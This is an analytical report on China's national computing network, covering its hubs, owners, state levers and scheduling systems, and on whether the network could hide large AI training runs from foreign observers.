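# China's national computing network and whether it could hide large AI training runs

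## What is China's national computing network, and what could be hidden in it?

China's national integrated computing network (全国一体化算力网) is a state programme to connect data centres across the country, monitor their capacity and assign computing work among them. It grew out of East Data, West Computing (东数西算), a project the central government launched in February 2022 to steer the building of large data centres into eight regions, many of them in the energy-rich west. Officials often compare the network to a water or power grid, meaning that a user should be able to draw on computing without knowing which building it comes from.

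If a company or ministry can draw on computing from anywhere in China, foreign governments and independent analysts might find it harder to tell when someone there is training a very large AI model, and for whom. Whether the network has that effect depends on what it connects, how it moves work around, and how much outsiders could see before it existed.

### Basic terms

A data centre is one or more buildings full of servers that store and process data. China had 633 large and very large data centres in 2023, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), an analysis for an Estonian defence think tank. Most data centres do ordinary work such as hosting websites and keeping records. AI work runs mainly on specialised processors that do huge numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. These are called AI chips or accelerators, and Chinese sources count them in "cards". By mid-2026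 China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 of these chips each, according to *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (TechNode, 2026).

AI chips are used for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, over weeks or months until it predicts its data well. One such computation is a training run. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study of AI data centres by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, gives a rule of thumb for the difference in scale. Training a large general-purpose model from scratch takes a cluster of about 10,000 chips, while a centre with perhaps a tenth of that computing power or less can run finished models or train small ones of around ten billion parameters.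 Inference still takes a lot of computing power in total because models are used so often. In March 2026 Chinese users and programs used more than 140 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, over a thousand times the level of two years earlier, according to the newspaper feature *织就算力一张网* (2026) ("Weaving one computing network").

Chinese officials measure capacity in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a quintillion (10^18) arithmetic operations per second, but a figure in EFLOPS means little unless the number format is also given. Hanso explains that 16-bit arithmetic is less exact but faster and suits AI, while 32-bit arithmetic is slower and 64-bit slower still. His table of regional progress mixes formats. Ningxia had 31 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 and the Zhangjiakou cluster near Beijing had 22.8, but the Ningxia figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and the Zhangjiakou figure is for 32-bit, so Zhangjiakou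 may well have had more computing power.

Analysts outside China often convert such totals into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would have the same peak speed. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 1 EFLOPS in that format equals about 1,000 H100s. In standard 32-bit arithmetic the chip is roughly fifteen times slower, so 1 EFLOPS equals about 15,000 H100s. H100-equivalents also do not measure memory or the links between chips, both of which matter a great deal for training.

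The official term "intelligent computing" (智能算力) also appears throughout Chinese statistics on the subject. It means capacity suited to AI, which planners count separately from general-purpose computing and supercomputing. The term already had that meaning in the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, a 2023 policy from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and other agencies.

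### From eight hubs to one of six networks

The phrase "East Data, West Computing" first appeared in a March 2020 research paper from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. A pilot followed that September in Lanzhou, in the north-western province of Gansu. In May 2021 the planning agency and three other central bodies issued the founding document, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案* (an implementation plan for computing hubs). It divided the hub regions into two groups. Four regions with many users nearby were to find space to expand around their cities. The other four, which have renewable energy and cool weather, were to take in computing work from the whole country that doesn't need an immediate response.

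Early in 2022 the government approved construction in all eight hubs, along with ten data-centre clusters inside them, according to China Daily's *National computing network to synergize east and west* (2022). The formal launch was on 17 February.

| Computing hub | Clusters | Location of the clusters | Role in the 2021 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Hebei, north-west of Beijing | Serve heavy local demand |
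| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta; Wuhu | Around Shanghai; Anhui | Serve heavy local demand |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Northern Guangdong | Serve heavy local demand |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing | Chengdu in Sichuan; Chongqing | Serve heavy local demand |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Near Guiyang, in the south-west | Take work from elsewhere |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Near Hohhot, in the north | Take work from elsewhere |
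| Gansu | Qingyang | Eastern Gansu, in the north-west | Take work from elsewhere |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Western Ningxia, in the north-west | Take work from elsewhere |

The table doesn't cover every Chinese data centre. Xinjiang has no hub, but according to Hanso, the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary and commercial body there, was responsible for 37 data centres in 2025, with ten more under construction. One project, in a city 50 kilometres from the border with Kazakhstan, has a planned capacity of 5 EFLOPS.

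In December 2023 five central bodies issued implementing opinions that tied the hubs to a national network. The opinions called for the hubs to take more than 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). They also called for green energy to supply at least 80% of the data centres' power, according to South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year*. Building did concentrate in the eight hubs, which held more than 80% of China's intelligent (AI) computing by the end of March 2026, according to *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, *People's Daily*, 2026). That figure is a share of all existing AI capacity, while the 2023 target was a share of new capacity of every kind, so it does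 not strictly prove that the hubs met the target.

The network became a higher political priority on 28 April 2026, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, called for more planning and building of six networks: water, power, computing, communications, underground city pipes and logistics. The planning agency expected investment across all six to exceed 7 trillion yuan in 2026, according to the newspaper feature *关键落子 筑牢高质量发展“压舱石”* (2026). Part of the motive was economic stimulus. Xinhua's *China's massive infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization* (2026) tied the initiative to weak demand at home and uncertainty abroad.

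Planners now describe the network's geography as "8+10+3". The government has kept the eight hubs and ten clusters and added three zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

The newest numerical targets come from the five-year plan for the information and communications industry, which MIIT published on 7 September 2026. According to China Daily's *Connecting nation's computing networks* (2026), the ministry wants 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing by 2030 and 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure over the five years. The plan also sets goals for mobile coverage and broadband, so the investment has to cover base stations and fibre as well as AI data centres. The total is only slightly more than the 3.7 trillion yuan of the previous five years.

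The capacity target is about six times the 2025 level of 1,590 EFLOPS. By June 2026, China had reached 2,185 EFLOPS, up 177% in a year. Capacity would need to grow only about 40% a year from there to meet the target.

In the same plan, MIIT says it wants single sites with clusters of 10,000 chips, 100,000 chips and more, preferably Chinese-made, alongside smaller inference centres near demand. *十万卡集群将越来越多，事关国产算力，重磅部署* (2026), by the state broadcaster's news service 央视新闻, quotes this passage at length. So the state is pooling scattered capacity while also building very large single sites. In October the Party's cyberspace commission used a national informatisation plan to repeat the call to speed up the network, according to 第一财经's *国家信息化“十五五”规划* (2026).

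### Siting and connecting are different things

East Data, West Computing and the national computing network do different jobs, though writers often treat them as one project. Hanso describes the hubs and clusters as forming the network, and Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) likens East Data, West Computing to a power grid. The two are easy to confuse because the 2021 hub plan already called for scheduling across regions and a shared pool of computing resources.

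East Data, West Computing governs where data centres are built, using the usual tools of Chinese industrial planning: approved locations, energy quotas, land and entry standards. The 2021 plan also sorted computing work by how quickly results are needed. Work for high-frequency trading and connected cars stays in city data centres, with a one-way delay of no more than 10 milliseconds. The target for the clusters is 20 milliseconds. The four hubs that take work from elsewhere were to start with offline analysis, background processing and backup.

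The national computing network connects data centres regardless of location and schedules work among them. Gao Wen, who heads the Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, defines it as high-speed links between scattered data centres, supercomputing centres and AI computing centres, which people can then use on demand. Hubei, in central China, has no hub, but the provincial branch of the state telecom company China Mobile has 27 city data centres there. Wang and Wu write that the branch pools computing from across the province, includes idle machines that belong to others, and reaches the eight hubs in 10 milliseconds. Zhongwei is one of the ten official clusters, but a business manager there said in 2025 that its data centre still mostly rented out rack space and did little computing for clients.

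The 2021 plan, written before the boom in large language models, did not list AI training as suitable work. The only AI work it listed was inference, which it grouped with jobs that need a quick response. But training fits the scheme well because it can tolerate delay between the customer and the machines. Zhang Xianghong, who leads a national working group on data infrastructure standards, groups it with film rendering as a job that can wait in a slower queue. In principle, the network can therefore send a training job to almost any site with enough suitable chips. How it picks a site, and whether several distant sites can share one run, are separate technical questions.

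### The official reasons

Moving data centres west is meant to cut costs. Huanqiu's *东数”真正“西算”还要过几关* reports that in 2023 about 80% of the data centres in use were still in the crowded provinces and big cities where most internet users are, and where land, water and power are expensive. Seaton Huang's *China’s Latest National Infrastructure Project Spotlights Computing Capabilities*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, cites an estimate that land in Beijing cost almost twelve times as much as in Ningxia in 2021, and electricity 1.5 times as much. Green power in Inner Mongolia now costs around 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and operators there can cool their machines with outside air for nearly ten months of the year. The government also wants investment and jobs in its poorer regions.

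Huang doubted the market logic even in 2022, since technology firms would rather compute close to their customers on the coast. Hanso reports that a private line carrying one gigabit per second rented for about 160,000 yuan a month, which for some tasks was three-quarters of the total cost. Such prices support Huang's doubt because they limit the value of Gansu's cheap power to a firm in Shanghai.

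Officials' case for the network starts with idle capacity. Provinces and cities built their own facilities to their own standards, creating what Chinese commentators call islands of computing. A Beijing industry association found that only 34 to 41% of the rack space in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters was in use. To address this, MIIT's interconnection plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aims to link public computing across different owners and chip designs, with common standards by 2026 and most of the country's public capacity connected by 2028. An executive at the computer maker Sugon said that scheduling across centres had raised use of one such network, run from Zhengzhou, from under 50% to full load. That is a supplier's figure for its own system, but an increase is plausible because customers in different places and industries need machines at different hours.

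The last official reason is to give small firms access to computing, since they cannot afford their own clusters. MIIT's programme for them includes "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks", according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Some cities also subsidise small firms' computing costs. Hohhot sets aside 50 million yuan a year for computing vouchers, as 廉 (2026) reported in the newspaper of the National Bureau of Statistics.

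None of these reasons involves secrecy. That is weak evidence about intent, because a government that wanted to hide training runs would be unlikely to publish that aim. But the network makes sense for these reasons alone, so its existence isn't a sign that the government wants to hide training runs.

### Four things that might be hidden

"Hiding a training run" can mean several things, and a state might manage one of them and fail at another. Four need separate treatment:

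1. that the capacity exists, meaning how many AI chips China has and how fast they are;
2. where it is, meaning which sites hold the chips and how many each site has;
3. that a large run is under way, meaning that someone is using thousands of those chips for weeks to train one model;
4. whom or what the run serves, meaning who ordered the model and what they want it for.

Hohhot, home of the Horinger cluster, publicises its computing capacity, which 廉 puts at more than 125 EFLOPS, 96% of it for AI. A foreign reader can therefore learn, at least roughly, what capacity exists and where it is, but not whether one customer used a large part of it for two months, or whether that customer was a chatbot company or a military institute. In Langfang, an hour's drive from Beijing, 36 data centres serve Huawei, the online retailer JD.com and many other firms. An observer could locate every one of them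 without knowing whose models were being trained there.

A secret facility would pose the opposite problem. If the government filled an unlisted building with chips that appear in no public statistic, outsiders might miss both the capacity and its use. This would require chips, power and secrecy, but not a national network. Connecting existing data centres doesn't add chips or move buildings. If pooling helps concealment at all, it probably matters most for hiding whether a large run is under way and whom it serves.

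China might hide these things from foreign intelligence services and from independent foreign analysts who work from public sources. Both have reason to look for very large training runs, because such a run is an early sign of a more capable model and any future agreement to limit these runs would depend on someone noticing them.

Beijing can see much more of the network than foreign observers can. Wang and Wu report that by June 2026 a test platform at the Pengcheng Laboratory was already monitoring about 72% of the country's intelligent computing, with live data on where capacity is and how busy it is. In September MIIT announced that coordinated monitoring had become nationwide. The network would probably make it harder for a province or a company to hide a large run from the central government, because scheduling requires data on the machines. Foreign observers have only the totals that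 ministries choose to publish and whatever they can work out for themselves.

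## Who owns the data centres, and how far can the state direct them?

The computing that the network connects belongs to a mix of three state telecom companies, the large internet companies, Huawei, local governments and private data-centre operators. Several of them may share one building. A landlord owns the hall, the power supply and the cooling, while tenants own the servers and decide what runs on them. An official who wants to direct a particular machine first has to know who owns it.

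### The owners

The three state telecom carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, own most of the long-distance fibre between data centres and have also become large computing companies. China Mobile had 112.7 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in 16-bit arithmetic in mid-2026, according to its half-year accounts (中国移动, *2026年半年度报告*, 2026). That equals about 113,000 H100s. If the national total of 2,185 EFLOPS counts machines in the same way, China Mobile has about 5% of it, including machines it leases from others.

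The best available figure for all three carriers together is older and rougher. Wallstreetcn's *The three major telecom operators have launched a battle for computing power* (2025) put their combined capacity at more than 100 EFLOPS in September 2025. The national total was then around 800 EFLOPS, so the carriers had perhaps an eighth of it.

China Mobile plans a large expansion, and China Daily reports that the contracted scale of its AI data centres exceeds 7 GW of electrical power, without saying how much of that has been built. The company's present AI computing, equivalent to about 113,000 H100s, could use only a small part of it. That many H100s would draw under 0.2 GW with their servers and cooling, and chips that needed three times the power for the same work would draw about 0.5 GW. The rest must be unbuilt or meant for other machines, many of them probably owned by customers. Hosting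 is already the larger business. In the first half of 2026, China Mobile earned 19 billion yuan from data centres and 5.3 billion from AI computing services.

Private companies matter at least as much in the cloud market, where customers rent computing by the hour or by the task. Six clouds hold most of this market, according to CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a study of AI computing services. The carriers own three of them, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent own one each. CAICT doesn't give each company's share. A list of cloud sellers also leaves out machines that companies keep for their own products. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is one of China's largest buyers of AI chips, isn't among the six.

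Spending gives some idea of the private companies' size relative to the state-owned carriers. Tencent's capital spending was 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to *算力网建设序幕拉开* (2026), a set of China Securities Journal articles on the network. The server tenders that Wallstreetcn reported for China Mobile and China Unicom in 2025 totalled about 13 billion yuan. The comparison is rough because Tencent's figure covers more than servers.

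Huawei is harder to place because it makes AI chips, sells cloud services and helps local governments build data centres. In Chengdu, it set up an AI computing centre with two state-owned companies for about 1.5 billion dollars. Specialist companies such as GDS and VNET also own data centres and rent space in them to others.

### The Strider and SCSP study

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider and SCSP, gives a more detailed list of owners. Strider is an American company that sells intelligence on foreign states' activities, and SCSP (the Special Competitive Studies Project) is a non-profit that works to strengthen America's position in AI. They found 207 Chinese-owned AI computing and supercomputing centres announced before March 2025, of which 106 were operating.

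They then identified 318 owners, operators and AI technology suppliers behind these sites: 228 companies, 77 government bodies and 13 universities or research institutes. Most of the government bodies were local governments or agencies that run high-tech zones. Government bodies made up about a quarter of the organisations, but the state's share is higher because some of the companies, like Huawei's two partners in Chengdu, are state-owned.

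The study's best-known finding is that 88 of 856 organisations have ties to the Chinese military, the defence industry or entities under US restrictions. Strider reached 856 by adding the direct parents of the 228 companies to its first list of 318 organisations. It counted 602 parents, which would make the total 920. Strider doesn't explain the difference of 64, though some parents may already have been on the first list.

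The ties vary a great deal in strength:

| Type of tie | Organisations | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 59 | Includes registered suppliers to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and companies that the US government calls "Chinese military companies" |
| Defence industry | 53 | For example, buying from or selling to state arms conglomerates |
| US restrictions | 29 | Owner, subsidiary, supplier or customer of an entity on a US restricted list |

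The three rows add up to 141, which means many organisations have more than one kind of tie. None of the categories requires the military to own a data centre or run anything in it. A company counts if it has registered to supply the PLA, whatever it sells, and in some cases the tie may belong only to a parent company. The US designation is also broad and has covered China Mobile's parent. The study found a more specific tie, joint AI research with PLA-affiliated institutes since 2017, for 25 of the original 318 organisations.

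Strider and SCSP count organisations and don't say how much computing the 88 control. A carrier counts the same as a small equipment supplier, so "about 10% of organisations" could mean far more or far less than 10% of the chips. Strider also relies partly on proprietary data and gives its sources only on request. The study is good evidence that companies with military business are common in this industry, but much weaker evidence about who can control the machines.

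### Which agency does what

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, decides the national layout and presents it to the public (人民日报, 2026, reporting from a June press conference). The National Data Administration, a newer body under the NDRC, has been responsible for advancing the network since late 2023. At its first annual work conference, its head, Liu Liehong, promised faster construction and a better balance between regions (Cai, *China's new data agency plans fast track to powerful national computing network*). At the time, the administration expected the network to be running by 2025.

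MIIT regulates the telecom industry and handles the network's technical standards, monitoring and capacity targets. Provinces and cities provide land, power and subsidies, and many have built their own computing platforms.

These roles overlap. MIIT issued its 2023 action plan with five other bodies, including the internet regulator and SASAC, the commission that supervises centrally owned state companies. The NDRC wasn't one of them, although the plan sets out where data centres should go. The agencies' investment figures are also hard to reconcile. The NDRC expects 4 trillion yuan of direct investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). That is more than MIIT's figure of 3.8 trillion for all information infrastructure, so the two agencies must be counting different things.

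The result is a collection of separate networks, some for one industry and some for one region, according to CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026). CAICT writes that users still struggle to find computing power owned by others, move work to it and use it well. CAICT helps MIIT design the remedy, so it has some reason to stress the problem, but Tencent and other companies describe similar difficulties.

### What each lever can do

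An official who wants a large training run on particular machines has several possible ways to arrange it, most of them designed for other purposes.

A large data centre project must pass an energy review before building starts, and provincial officials carry out most of these reviews. The 2023 plan also calls for a stronger case for new projects in areas where less than half the rack space is in use. But later that year the central government demanded "rigid implementation" of its hub policy, which Strider and SCSP take as a sign that builders had not fully followed it. Siting and energy approval let officials control where a data centre is built and how much power it may use, but not which jobs it runs. Still, a company that needs permission for its next site has good reason to cooperate.

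Cities can influence where companies run their computing by subsidising it. Shanghai pays a tenth of the rent when a company trains a large model on machines in the city. Hohhot's computing vouchers come from a budget of 128 million yuan a year, 20 million of which is for AI-model vouchers, 廉 reports. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, subsidises both computing and electricity, and its 2-billion-yuan industry fund has already paid out more than half its money, according to Zhang Lulu and Xu Wuxin (2026). Companies are free to refuse these subsidies, but one that accepts presumably has to tell the city what the computing is for, so local officials may learn something about who is training models.

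An official can put a job on a chosen machine by paying for it, as any other customer can. Shanghai's Pudong district agreed to pay China Mobile's local branch 50.7 million yuan for a cloud platform with a year of service, under 上海市浦东新区大数据中心's *中国（上海）自贸区基础云平台2026年建设项目的合同*. Another district, Fengxian, rents cloud capacity from the same branch for 4.8 million yuan a year, under 上海市奉贤区大数据中心's *2026-2027年度区政务云互联网中心（二）云资源租赁的合同*. Both are commercial contracts under ordinary procurement law, even though the state controls both sides. They show that state agencies normally have to pay to use a carrier's machines, though district governments buying office computing are weak evidence of how a ministry would arrange a secret project.

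The state influences which chips data centres use. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Two months later Reuters reported that officials had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if a project was less than 30% complete. These instructions don't determine which jobs the machines run. But officials gave them privately and expected private companies to comply, which suggests that a quiet request to lend out machines might work too.

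Owning the carriers gives the state much more direct control. China Mobile's state parent holds 68.67% of the listed company, so other shareholders can't outvote it, and the Communist Party chooses the top managers. China Mobile said its chief executive left in February 2026, and another executive director in June, because of job transfers. Its chairman, Chen Zhongyue, speaks of the company's duty as a central state enterprise and has promised to help build the national network and a range of Chinese-made computing, according to Huanqiu. China Mobile has also set up a computing office to plan, build and schedule its capacity centrally. If a senior official asked for several thousand chips for two months, the company would have the motive and the internal organisation to provide them.

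The state's ability to direct this computing has practical limits. China Mobile's AI computing is spread over many sites, it leases some of the machines, and it can't assign the servers that customers own and keep in its halls. The shared facilities that the state has set up for its own companies can also be small. Huanqiu reports that one in Chengdu, run by China Mobile, serves 23 central state companies for storage, analysis and model training, and has 1.675 EFLOPS of AI computing. In 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 1,700 H100s, well short of CAICT's 10,000-chip rule of thumb for training a large general-purpose model.

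Finally, the state has legal powers to requisition property. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, the authorities can requisition civilian facilities, equipment and premises, which would include data centres, if the state has decided to mobilise and its reserves can't meet the need in time. Owners must comply, and the state must return the property and compensate them for losses. But the standing committee of the national legislature must first decide on a general or partial mobilisation, and the president then issues the order, so this would be a drastic and rather public way to obtain computing power. The Civil Code separately allows requisition for urgent needs such as disaster relief and epidemic control, which wouldn't normally cover training an AI model.

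The National Intelligence Law of 2017 has a lower threshold and fits secret work better. It obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 17 also lets intelligence officers take priority use of vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, or requisition them, when their work requires it. The article doesn't mention computing, but an agency could argue that it covers a data centre and the equipment inside, and a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse. The law is therefore a plausible basis for a confidential order about particular machines, at least if the model is for an intelligence agency. Whether it would cover a model for an economic ministry or an ordinary company is less clear.

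### Command or market?

Some official language suggests that Beijing commands a pool of computing. According to Peng's *China is spending billions on a national computing network*, Liu argued in the Party journal Qiushi that a unified computing system would use resources better, cut costs and help China achieve scientific breakthroughs. Xinhua describes a national service platform that will "centrally pool" the country's computing and is connecting to platforms in all 31 provincial-level regions. Experts from the carriers told the China Securities Journal that the aim was to plan the country's scattered facilities as a whole. Strider and SCSP go further and call the build-out a state-driven campaign rather than a market trend.

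Other officials emphasise the role of the market. In June 2026 the NDRC said that market forces would play the "decisive" role in building the network. In July its spokesperson Jiang Yi said that computing relies mainly on investment by enterprises and would leave a lot of room for private money. In the feature article *织就算力一张网*, Yu Xiaoyu, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Macroeconomic Research, also describes the sector as highly market-based.

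These statements shouldn't count for much on their own. The Party has promised the market a "decisive role" since 2013 and has run large industrial programmes throughout, and "enterprises" also includes the state-owned carriers. How the network operates is better evidence, and it fits the market reading well. The platform that Xinhua describes as a central pool operates as a marketplace, with more than 200 suppliers, 2,000 computing products and 10,000 business users. The 2023 plan only "encourages" companies to explore shared scheduling. MIIT's *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* (2025), which sought better technology, made participation voluntary. One of its goals was a system that could manage at least five computing centres together by 2026.

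MIIT's interconnection plan covers only what CAICT calls "public" computing, which probably means capacity that companies offer to outside customers. If so, Tencent and ByteDance can keep the clusters on which they train their own models out of the network, and those clusters would be among the most important for a very large run.

Company executives don't sound as if they expect to hand those machines over. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told the China Securities Journal that scheduling matters when computing is scarce, but that a national network is far more complicated than outsiders think. His answer to the shortage was for Tencent to make better use of its existing computing. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing supplier DataCanvas, welcomed the new fibre links but said that customers should decide how to combine capacity from different suppliers, because they care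 most about the cost. Both men have a commercial interest in this view, since Tencent needs its chips for its own products and an independent supplier like DataCanvas could lose customers to a central scheduler. Those interests are also a good reason to expect companies to try to keep control of their machines.

In everyday operation, the network looks like a loosely coordinated market in which the state owns some of the largest sellers. The view that the state commands the network is more convincing in exceptional cases. If China's leaders badly wanted a particular model, they could pressure a carrier through its managers, or a private company through its need for permits and official goodwill. Neither would require a national network. If secrecy mattered, a single carrier would probably be the better choice, because more people would know about the job if it were spread over many suppliers.

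## How does the network find and assign computing across sites?

A customer who rents computing through the national computing network usually gets machines at a single site. The network helps find that site, check that it has free capacity and move the data there. Several systems do this side by side. Officials now monitor data centres in every province, but most of China's AI computing doesn't appear to be for rent through any of these systems.

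### Four overlapping systems

MIIT oversees two of these platforms. Its China Computing Platform counts data centres, monitors how busy they are and has an online marketplace attached. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reports that ten provincial platforms had joined by August 2025. All 31 had joined by 13 September 2026, when Xinhua reported the announcement of nationwide monitoring.

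MIIT's other system is a set of interconnection nodes, which give computing for sale a standard code so that buyers can search across owners. There is one national node, and MIIT had approved 17 regional ones by mid-2026, 央视新闻 reported. The three carriers' local branches and the provincial power grid jointly run the Guizhou node, according to *Guizhou named among first national computing power interconnection hubs* (2026). An industry can also have its own node. Shanghai's call for applications requires the company building one to have registered capital of at least 50 million yuan, and gives MIIT the final say.

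The National Supercomputing Internet connects supercomputing and AI centres and sells time on them, much like a shopping site. By May 2026 it had more than 30 centres and over 200,000 GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip, according to CCTV News (央视新闻). Its core site in Zhengzhou runs 60,000 Chinese-made AI chips.

The carriers also have their own schedulers. China Mobile's "computing network brain" (算网大脑) and China Telecom's Xirang (息壤) place work on the carriers' machines and on idle machines that other owners have connected.

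| System | Who runs it | Main job | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Computing Platform | MIIT, with provincial platforms | Counting and monitoring, plus a marketplace | 31 provinces, over 10,000 business users |
| Interconnection nodes | MIIT nationally; local companies and public bodies in the regions | Codes, search and matching | 117 EFLOPS from 136 providers (December 2025) |
| National Supercomputing Internet | A consortium of over 200 members | Selling scientific and AI computing | Over 30 centres, over 200,000 GPUs |
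| Carriers' schedulers | China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom | Placing jobs on their own and others' machines | Over 60 EFLOPS in trial networks (around the end of 2025) |

These sizes can't be added together because one machine may belong to several systems. For example, China Mobile's computers in Sichuan are in the company's own scheduler and also have codes from the Sichuan node. The Pengcheng Laboratory's monitoring platform seems to be another system.

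MIIT's 2025 action plan for interconnection is supposed to connect the parts of the network. By the end of 2026, MIIT wants common standards, working platforms at national, regional and industry level, and links between the public computing of the country's leading providers. By 2028, most public computing should be connected, and a user should be able to find and obtain available machines in real time. MIIT's explanation of the plan describes connected computing as something a user can query, communicate with and call on.

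The 2026 target is partly met, since the national node exists and regional ones have approval. The part about leading providers is harder to check, because the plan doesn't name the companies or specify how much of their computing must be connected.

### Registering a site

A data centre may register twice, once for the official count and once to sell computing.

The count covers quite small sites. *关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2025), a notice from Shanghai's economic commission, gave companies in the city a week in January 2025 to register every centre with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each. That is 250 kilowatts, enough for fewer than 200 H100s, so a cluster of 10,000 would be more than fifty times the threshold. The commission was carrying out a national instruction from MIIT, and other provinces probably use the same threshold.

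Companies entered these figures themselves, so the count's accuracy depended on their answers. MIIT has been replacing manual reports with automatic ones and planned to finish by the end of 2026.

MIIT's construction plan for the nodes sets out a separate procedure for sites that want to sell computing through them. The owner registers with the regional node's service centre, receives a unique code and files it with the national node. The region also adds the code to its own library. The code gives the owner, industry, location, type of computing and technical specification. It works a little like a web address, and CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告(2025 年)* (2026) explains that it can point to a city, a server or even a single chip. By December 2025 the national node had collected about 1.02 million codes.

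Companies run the customer-facing parts of a regional node, but MIIT's provincial branches build the code register and the monitoring system themselves, so the regulator doesn't have to rely on carriers to report what is connected.

### Reporting capacity and load

After a site registers, it reports what machines it has and how busy they are. MIIT's construction plan lists only broad categories of information that regional nodes must send to the national node, such as resources, scheduling and applications.

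Xiamen, a port city in Fujian, has published a much more detailed specification for the centres that report to its own platform. Each centre sends the city a daily report on:

- every AI chip, with its own ID, brand, model, speed and the server that holds it;
- every customer, with its name, official organisation number and industry;
- how much computing each customer rented that day, split into Chinese-made and Nvidia chips;
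- how hard each customer's machines worked in each hour, including chip use, chip memory and network traffic.

The centre also uploads its contracts, including their value and start and end dates. Each contract needs a purpose code, but the 13 codes are sectors such as transport, medicine, finance and farming, and none distinguishes training from inference. An official could still make a good guess, because a customer who keeps thousands of chips almost fully busy for six weeks is probably training a model.

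Xiamen's records have gaps, too. The specification labels every reporting pool "public", which suggests that it leaves out clusters that companies keep for themselves. It also calls for the name of the customer that rents from the centre. If that customer is a cloud company that rents the machines out again, the city presumably sees the cloud company's name and not the final user's.

Xiamen is one city, and others may ask for less. It is also unclear how much of this detail reaches Beijing. CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, told Xinhua that the national platform can now determine how much computing exists and track how it is running. The platform has gathered billions of monitoring records, which may or may not include customers' names.

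### From request to finished job

A city platform can help developers who can't find enough chips nearby get computing elsewhere. CAICT's study of AI computing services describes how a laboratory that grew out of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used Shenzhen's platform to get machines in Guizhou, about 1,000 kilometres away, and trained its large model there.

The customer first describes the job. In CAICT's design, a file lists the customer, how many processors and how much memory the job needs, which kind of chip it runs on and where the data is. Each job gets an ID number, which lets the platform track it until it finishes. The platform may therefore have more information about a job's type than Xiamen's contract codes provide. But this applies only to customers who submit a whole job. Many rent machines and log in instead, so the platform doesn't need a description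 of what they run.

The platform then compares the request with its list of registered machines. Shenzhen's system weighs speed, price, location and network quality. The system in Hubei also lets customers ask for the cheapest option, the fastest or the one with the most green power.

A node is mainly a directory at this stage. It gives a cloud company, carrier or other licensed reseller details of suitable machines and network routes, and the reseller then makes the deal and sends the job. Nothing in MIIT's construction plan lets a node put a job on machines whose owner has not offered them.

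Next, the data has to reach the chosen site. The customer can use the public internet or order a dedicated line. By June 2026 China had more than 70 transmission corridors, which are high-capacity routes between the hubs and other important regions. Data now takes about 20 milliseconds to travel between hubs, according to CCTV News, and as little as 12.4 milliseconds from the Chengdu-Chongqing hub.

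However, Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, which draws on a 2025 Reuters report, notes that many western data centres missed the 20-millisecond target. Both accounts could be right, because the broadcaster's figure is newer and describes the routes between hubs, which may be fast even if a particular building has a slow connection to them.

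Training can tolerate such delays, so the line's bandwidth matters much more. Fifty terabytes of text, roughly what some large language models have trained on, would take more than four days to send at one gigabit per second and just over an hour at 100 gigabits.

Fang Lei of DataCanvas told the China Securities Journal that a network line that might once have cost over a million yuan a year now costs 200,000 to 300,000. He thinks the lower price turned scheduling between regions from a technical idea into a business.

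Finally, the site runs the job, reports the job's progress and machine use to the platform, and returns the result. The customer typically pays by the card-hour, meaning one AI chip for one hour.

### Job placement and cross-site training

The Shenzhen laboratory's model is an example of job placement, because the whole job went to machines in one region. Cross-site training, in which distant data centres work on one model at the same time, is much harder because the chips have to exchange results constantly. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that cross-site training was still in short-distance trials. The platforms mostly do job placement, although some advertise more. Hubei's, for example, offers training across regions and on different kinds of chips.

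Cao Zhennan, a deputy director at China's national research centre for high-performance computers, told Huanqiu that the average user of the National Supercomputing Internet draws on about three centres at once. A user may be running separate jobs at each centre, or separate steps of one project, so the figure doesn't mean that three centres are training one model. Drug design, for instance, combines physical simulations with AI models, and the two can run on different machines because they only need to pass results along occasionally.

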